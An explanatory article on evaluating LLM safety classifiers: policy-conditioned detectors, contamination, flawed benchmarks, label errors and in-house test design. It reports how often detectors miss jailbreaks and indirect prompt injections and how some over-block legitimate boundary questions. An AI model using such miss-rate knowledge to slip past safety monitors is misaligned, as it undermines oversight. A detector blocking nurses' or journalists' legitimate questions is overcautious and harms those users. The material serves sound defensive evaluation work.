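The model learned to recognise familiar harms from the safety datasets, but they did little to help it follow new rules. The synthetic policies helped with both. The finished 8-billion-parameter detector scored 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. Answering without reasoning first lowered the detector's score by only 0.6 points.

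Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, has 8 billion parameters and accepts any criterion written in ordinary language. Like the original Granite Guardian, it was trained on both human-labelled and synthetic examples, according to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*. On a test of whether answers obey several instructions at once, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 0.844. Version 3.3 scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing.

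These instructions are mostly about form, such as putting the whole answer in quotation marks. A detector can check that without judging intent, so the gain may not carry over to a policy on medical advice. On ordinary safety tests, the average F1 fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79. Turning on written reasoning didn't improve either result, so an operator can probably leave it off to save time. IBM Research warns that custom criteria "require testing" and that the detector was trained only on English.

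### How well detectors handle an unfamiliar policy

The best evidence on transfer comes from *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, ACL 2026), which compared five detectors with general models from the same families. The paper treated one widely used taxonomy of harms as familiar and a set of financial risks as new. The financial test has 2,333 prompts in eight categories, such as disclosing confidential information. Each model received the relevant policy along with the prompt.

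| Detector | Recall, familiar policy (Aegis 2.0) | Recall, financial policy | F1, financial policy | General model's F1, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

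All five detectors missed more violations under the financial policy. Some of the increase could be because financial violations are harder to recognise, but that can't explain why four of the five detectors did worse than the general models on the same prompts. Safety training seems to have made these detectors less able to follow a new policy.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to vary the policy during training. They started with 24,096 examples from Aegis 2.0 and made a second version of each in one of two ways:

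- **Deleting categories.** They removed between one and five categories from the policy and renumbered the rest. For a forbidden prompt, they always kept at least one category that it violated.
- **Editing the rules.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed or added a rule so that an allowed prompt became forbidden. For example, a question about whether people may eat any animal became a violation after the model added a category on the ethical treatment of animals.

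With ordinary training on Aegis 2.0, a 1-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.71 on the financial test. With the varied policies it reached 0.83, and its score on Aegis 2.0 stayed at 0.87. Repeating the original examples instead of varying them gave 0.67, so the gain didn't come from the extra volume of data. A 2-billion-parameter model gained less. Ordinary training lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.75, and the varied policies brought it back to 0.80.

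The financial policy wasn't completely new to the finished detectors either, because the team used 800 other financial prompts as validation data during development. The 1-billion-parameter detector was also much better at spotting violations than at identifying their financial category, where its F1 was only 0.39.

Neither kind of change turns a forbidden prompt into an allowed one. Liu and colleagues explain that this direction is harder to automate because a harmful prompt may break several rules at once. But the health company changed its policy in this direction, and the experiments don't show whether a detector trained this way would start allowing questions about maximum doses.

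### When a detector ignores the policy

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took forbidden examples and removed from the policy only the rules that each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. A general model with 4 billion parameters did so in 82% of cases when it reasoned first, although the two models were about equally good at detecting violations with the full policy.

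The policy does have some effect on DynaGuard. With every rule removed, it labeled almost everything safe. When it has a list of rules, it seems to look for suspicious content without always checking that one of them forbids that content. Changing the order of the rules also lowered its accuracy on another test from 81.7% to 74.2%.

A policy-conditioned detector can also learn shortcuts from its training data. If nearly every training policy forbids a certain kind of text, the detector can learn to flag it without reading the rule. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) points out that a custom policy can contradict the taxonomy a detector was trained on, in which case the detector has to override what it learned.

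Li and colleagues built a detector, LPG, to avoid this. No two of its training examples have the same list of rules, and it has to name the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard, which has twice as many parameters. Both were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

A company can check for it before switching policies. In the dose example, it would run all 5,000 questions under both versions of the policy. The verdict should change on the 1,500 affected questions and stay the same on the other 3,500.

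### Reading the policy or retraining

Speed is the main cost of reading the policy. Li and colleagues timed several models on one graphics processor, handling one request at a time. From their averages, it is possible to estimate how many processors would be needed for a million requests a day:

| Model | Average time per request | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 4B | 0.23 seconds | 3 |
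| LPG 4B | 0.75 seconds | 9 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 1.30 seconds | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning first | 8.38 seconds | 97 |

Handling requests in batches would lower all of these numbers. Going by the table, though, the written reasoning seems to add far more to them than reading the policy does. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models where moderate cost and speed are acceptable. For tighter cost or speed limits, it offers a detector for hate, abuse and profanity with only 38 million parameters.

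Policy-conditioned detectors can also be small. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained one with 0.6 billion parameters on conversations and agents' activity logs rewritten from 1,000 public examples. It scored an F1 of 74.9 on DynaBench, close to the 75.5 of DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version. On PolicyGuardBench, which tests web agents against written policies, it scored only 64.8, while a specialised detector scored 87.6. Results on PolicyGuardBench also vary with the setup. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 59.3 for DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version, while Li and colleagues report 77.0, so a published score is a poor substitute for a trial with the company's own policy.

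A small detector retrained for one policy is often more accurate than a model that reads the policy as part of its input. OpenAI found this with tens of thousands of good labels, and in *BARRED*, 1,000 synthetic examples per task were enough to beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Retraining is therefore usually the better choice for a company with a stable policy and heavy traffic. A model that reads the policy makes more sense when rules change every week or differ by customer. OpenAI recommends one when a developer has too few examples to train a good detector, when the subject is too nuanced for a small detector, or when careful, explainable labels matter more than speed.

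A company can also use both. On the day the dose rule changes, a policy-conditioned detector can take over the dose questions if it has passed the check on the 5,000 examples. It can also suggest new labels for those examples. Once people who know the policy have reviewed the labels, the company can retrain its small detector on the corrected data. Without that review, the small detector will learn to ignore any part of the new rule that the larger one ignores.

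## Testing a detector when the tests are flawed

A company that has trained or retrained a detector still has to test it, and the score can mislead in several ways. The detector may have been trained on the test prompts or on close variants of them. The test prompts may come from the same sources as its training data, or from the same generator. The test's labels may also be wrong, which can make a good detector look bad.

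### Keeping related prompts together

Developers usually split a dataset into training and test parts at random. That isn't enough for generated data, because many examples derive from the same text. Suppose a generator writes a forbidden prompt and an allowed counterpart, and a model translates both into ten languages, making 22 related texts. If the developer sends a random 10% of all texts to the test set, a test text will have about 19 of its 21 relatives in the training data.

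A detector that has memorised the English prompt as forbidden can then label the Spanish version correctly without applying the policy. Splitting a pair of similar harmful and harmless prompts between training and test data distorts the score less predictably. A detector trained on an arsonist's question might wrongly flag the fire investigator's version because the wording is similar, which would lower its score. In either case, the score partly measures what the detector has memorised about a topic instead of its ability to judge intent.

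The HaloGuard team avoids this by treating a prompt, its counterpart, all their translations and every disguised or reformatted version as one group. A fixed calculation assigns the whole group to training, evaluation or testing. Searching for matching text could miss related examples, because a prompt and its Thai translation may have no words in common. The team also keeps prompts from public benchmarks out of its own test set of 10,451 examples.

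Developers can contaminate a test without copying anything from it. The HaloGuard team ran its detector on the 17-language test PolyGuardPrompts at every major training iteration and used the results to adjust the mix of training data. A team that works this way keeps the changes that raise the score, so the test gradually stops being independent.

PolyGuardPrompts is a less independent test of HaloGuard than *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests. The paper calls it "genuinely out-of-distribution" because the test comes from WildGuardMix, while HaloGuard's data comes from its own policy files. But HaloGuard's generator also imitated the style of WildGuardMix prompts.

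Outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether a test set has contaminated its training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated three statistical methods on 25 language models. One method raised false alarms when the comparison texts were of a different kind from the suspected ones, another needed more text than a benchmark contains, and the third was too coarse to verify a particular test set. The paper concludes that such methods can't yet replace open records of the training data.

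Some publishers disclose possible overlap between training and test data. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Nemotron Content Safety* lists an NVIDIA detector's scores with a column for contamination, and the score on Aegis carries a warning sign. The detector learned from the labels in "Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2", according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2025), and a link in NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 content safety* (2026) identifies that dataset as Aegis 2.0. This is probably the reason for the warning. The detector's F1 on Aegis is 0.85, lower than its 0.89 on WildGuardMix, which has no warning. The warning doesn't include an estimate of how much any overlap raised the Aegis score.

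### A perfect score and a zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested a detector from the security company Protect AI on two datasets. The detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 records that were written by a language model and overlapped with public data. Its F1 was 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that the team considered unseen. They took this as evidence that the detector had memorised public examples and could not generalise to new attacks.

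The second test, however, does not match the detector's task. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built JBB-Behaviors from 100 harmful requests and 100 allowed requests on the same topics. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Protect AI built its detector to find prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model, and warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The requests in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests, which are neither injections nor jailbreaks.

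Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also tested this detector, and the results support the simpler explanation:

| Test | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GuardNet's own test | Injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | F1 of 1.000 |
| JBB-Behaviors | Plain harmful and harmless requests | F1 of 0.000 |
| Fomin's harmful requests | Plain harmful requests | 0% caught |
| Fomin's indirect injections | Instructions hidden in text that a model reads, such as emails | 8% caught |
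| Protect AI's test on unfamiliar datasets | 20,000 prompts | 99.7% recall |

The detector's zero on JBB-Behaviors was therefore to be expected. The 8% is more worrying, because detecting indirect injections is part of its task. Also, 45% of the harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors came from older datasets.

The perfect score is the more suspicious of the two. The 50 records included jailbreaks, and the detector caught them all, even though Protect AI warns that it can't detect jailbreaks. Its training data included a public dataset of jailbreaks, which may have contained similar text. The jailbreaks in the test may also have been worded like injections. Fifty records are also too few to be conclusive, since a detector with a true error rate of nearly 6% would still get all 50 right about one time in twenty.

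The F1 score of zero is also questionable. Neves and colleagues describe it as the detector's best F1 over a range of thresholds. Half of the JBB-Behaviors prompts are harmful, so a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. A search that included a low enough threshold could not have returned 0.000. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 is only slightly better than flagging everything, and at that score it wrongly flags 53% of the harmless prompts.

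### Familiar prompts and new ones

A detector can do badly on new prompts even if it was not trained on the old test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten detectors on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was 33.8% on the new ones.

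Accuracy scores on the two sets are hard to compare because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall avoids this problem because it counts only harmful prompts. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, and they are ranges because we can't tell from those scores how many of the ten new harmless prompts each detector got right.

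| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for the three best detectors, which caught most of the public harmful prompts but at most half of the new ones. Llama Guard 3's apparent loss of 26 points is almost entirely due to the change in mix, since it was about equally poor on both sets.

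The new set has other weaknesses. Young wrote the prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. One sample prompt is a general question about protective measures, which many policies would allow. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but that only shows they applied the same standard.

The dataset's description also contains an error. The counts for the five sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445, because the allowed prompts sum to 610 instead of 510. The published accuracies fit the smaller number, so the mistake is probably in the list of sources, not the results.

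Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is too large to be chance, even with a margin of error of about eight points on the new set. It may have happened because the public prompts were in the model's training data, or because the new prompts are harder. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination.

Young also argues for ranking detectors mainly by the size of the gap, which would put Granite Guardian 3.2 5B first. This is a poor rule, because a detector that guessed at random would have no gap. That version of Granite Guardian blocked only about half of the harmful prompts, let 12.5% through, and seems to have given no usable verdict on the rest. In about 11% of all its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would. A buyer should compare detectors by their error rates on new prompts, regardless of their scores on the old ones.

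### Leaving out a whole source

Fomin measured the effect of familiarity more directly, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity to detect injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

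In the usual test, prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 on this test. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. With four different language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Part of the explanation may be that the classifier learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Some of the datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so recognising the source is enough to get the label right. The sources are easy to recognise, as another classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. On one source, a set of harmless emails from the company Enron, accuracy was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it included none. Recognising the source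 can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

The AUC figures may exaggerate the loss a little. Fomin pooled the scores of many separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. A held-out dataset can also contain a kind of attack that no other dataset covers, so the test then measures more than familiarity with a source. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, fell by up to 25 points.

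Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, and the best of them recovered only 0.7 points. Developers can still measure the problem by leaving out each source in turn. This requires training one detector per source, which takes minutes for a simple classifier but could take too much compute for a large one. Holding out only one or two sources takes less compute. Mo and colleagues did this and found that Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 fell sharply on the sources missing from its GuardZoo training data.

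### Tests from the same generator

New prompts don't help if the same generator writes both the training data and the test, because the detector can score well by repeating the generator's mistakes. That may be one reason the detectors in *BARRED* did much better on synthetic examples than on human-labelled ones.

In GuardNet, Neves and colleagues used the same 50 model-written records to choose among versions of their detector and to test the final one, which may have inflated its score. The final version's F1 on those records was 0.77 with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 with a threshold of 0.65. Neves and colleagues state in one place that they set the threshold on separate data, but elsewhere they present 0.92 as the best result from trying different thresholds on the 50 records. If the second description is right, 0.92 is a best-case score. They warn developers not to tune thresholds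 on the final test.

The F1 of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors suggests how much the small test overstated performance. But this score can't show how much of the difference comes from synthetic text, because the objection about plain requests also applies to GuardNet.

Synthetic prompts are still useful for testing rules that real users rarely break. They should come from a different generator, and people who know the policy should decide the labels.

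### Wrong labels and disputed ones

Some of a detector's apparent errors are mistakes in the test. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 cases in which its detector disagreed with English benchmarks, and judged each one by HaloGuard's own policy files:

| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| The detector was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| The case was ambiguous | 41 | 2.9% |

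The team attributed 77% of the detector's apparent misses to labeling errors in the benchmark, but only 3% of its false alarms. The prompts it considered wrongly labeled as harmful included requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination. With the team's corrected labels, the smaller model's measured miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3.

The developer reviewed its own detector's errors, so the review could be biased in the detector's favor. However, the team accepted 97% of the false alarms it reviewed as real errors, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to flatter the detector. A difference in policy is a less obvious problem. If HaloGuard's policy is more permissive than the benchmarks' rules, even an honest review would excuse most of the misses and uphold most of the false alarms. A label that is wrong under HaloGuard's policy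 may have been correct under the policy the annotators used.

The corrected scores are therefore relevant to a company that wants to enforce HaloGuard's policy, but much less useful to a children's education company, which may well want to block jokes about men. Often no written rule can settle such a dispute because, as Kang and colleagues point out, many benchmarks use improvised categories that don't match any standard policy. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own allowed prompts are borderline and that AI companies might disagree about them.

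Even if everyone accepted the policy, the review would have a second limitation. The team checked only cases where the detector disagreed with the benchmark, so it couldn't find mistakes that the two share. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the detector disagrees with 100 of the labels. If reviewers find that 50 of those labels are wrong, the detector's measured error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But if 40 of the 900 labels it matched are also wrong, the detector made 90 mistakes in total, and its true error rate is 9%. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative because the team did not review every failure, but they may not be, because they leave out these shared mistakes.

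The correction to the smaller model's false positive rate, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is also hard to explain, because the team excused hardly any false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the fall to the relabelled misses, which increased the number of allowed prompts. If the rate is calculated over all the tests combined, that number would have to rise by about 30%. ToxicChat alone has roughly 4,700 allowed prompts, so the team would have needed at least 1,400 relabelled misses, about twice as many as it found. An average of the tests' separate rates could still fall this far if most of the changes were in small tests.

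### A current comparison of detectors

Companies that can't run their own tests often rely on published comparisons, such as the 2026 article *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The firm worked on it with NVIDIA, whose detectors are among those compared. Artificial Analysis says that it did the analysis independently and that the article is not a full benchmark.

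Each detector classified the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardMix's test set and 450 from XSTest. The firm averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight. It also reported recall and the share of safe prompts that each detector allowed. It timed the detectors on 450 of the prompts. It published the instructions it gave each detector, so others can check or repeat the work.

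This is a fair way to compare detectors on identical prompts, and reporting both kinds of error is much better than giving F1 alone. But the comparison has several of the faults described above:

- **Familiar data.** All three datasets have been public for years. WildGuard, one of the detectors, trained on the other part of WildGuardMix. The article does not discuss overlap with training data.
- **Uneven weights.** XSTest supplies 6% of the prompts but a third of the average score. The datasets also differ in their share of harmful prompts. A detector with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 0.92 on XSTest and 0.74 on ToxicChat.
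- **One policy for three standards.** Detectors such as gpt-oss-safeguard need a policy, so the firm wrote a broad one and used it for all three datasets. Their scores therefore depend partly on how well that policy happens to match each dataset's labels.

The comparison also covers only prompts, although some of the detectors can classify answers too. Artificial Analysis argues that future benchmarks should test whether a detector can apply a policy supplied at the time of use.

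More data from similar sources would not remove these faults. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 detectors on 79,331 examples, about eleven times as many, from four public datasets. One of these datasets, RealToxicityPrompts, covers toxic language. The HaloGuard team left out a multilingual test from the same family because insulting a chatbot is not the same as asking it for forbidden help. A detector built to judge requests could do badly on such text for the same reason Protect AI's detector failed on JBB-Behaviors.

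Published comparisons are a reasonable way to choose three or four candidates. To choose between those, a company needs its own test.

### Building a better test

The best test material is recent traffic from the company's own product, labelled by people under the policy that the detector will enforce. Prompts that users wrote after the developer collected the training data can't be in that data, but users repeat themselves, so the company still has to remove near-copies of training prompts. It also has to keep the test private and have the right to use the messages. If the product has no users yet, people who did not help create the training data can write test prompts, which the company can replace once it has real ones.

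Because violations are rare, the developer can save time by sampling flagged and unflagged prompts separately. Suppose a detector has read 100,000 prompts and flagged 5,000:

| | Prompts | Labelled by people | Forbidden in the sample | Estimated forbidden in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 90 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 95 |

The detector caught about 900 of 995 violations, a recall of 90%. It also flagged about 4,100 of the 99,005 allowed prompts, a false positive rate of 4.1%.

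The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two missed violations. Finding two is consistent with a true total of anywhere from about 11 to 343 misses, which would put recall between 72% and 99%. If people labelled 10,000 unflagged prompts and found ten violations, the range would narrow to between 84% and 95%. Labelling that many would take about 167 hours at one prompt a minute. A company that can't label this many should publish the range along with the estimate.

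Labellers should not see the detector's output, because it could influence their labels. At least two should read each difficult prompt, and the policy's owner should settle their disagreements. The policy will be unclear on some cases, and the developer should report these separately instead of forcing them into one class.

A language model can suggest labels, but its error rate may be higher than the one the test is meant to measure. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The best judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and the worst 56.0%. Newer models may do better, but a test in which 9% of the labels are wrong can't distinguish a false positive rate of 4% from one of 2%.

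Boundary cases need their own score because ordinary traffic can hide them:

| Allowed prompts | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| Near a policy boundary | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 149 | 1.5% |

An operator who saw only the overall rate of 1.5% would not know that the detector blocks half of the nurses, journalists and security staff who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Random traffic may contain too few of these questions, so the developer can add more, as long as the overall rate is calculated without them. Paired examples work well if the detector gets credit only when it judges both prompts correctly. If both prompts in each pair contain "accelerant", a detector that flags every prompt with that word would be right on half of the prompts but on none of the pairs.

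The developer should set the threshold on other data before running the test. Reviewers should then check the failures and a sample of the cases where the detector and the label agree. A separate test should measure how well the detector works against people who try to evade it. Fomin notes that a detector can handle unfamiliar datasets and still be vulnerable to new attacks.

Once developers change the detector in response to its failures on a test, that test is no longer independent. They can then move its prompts into the training data and draw a new test from more recent traffic.
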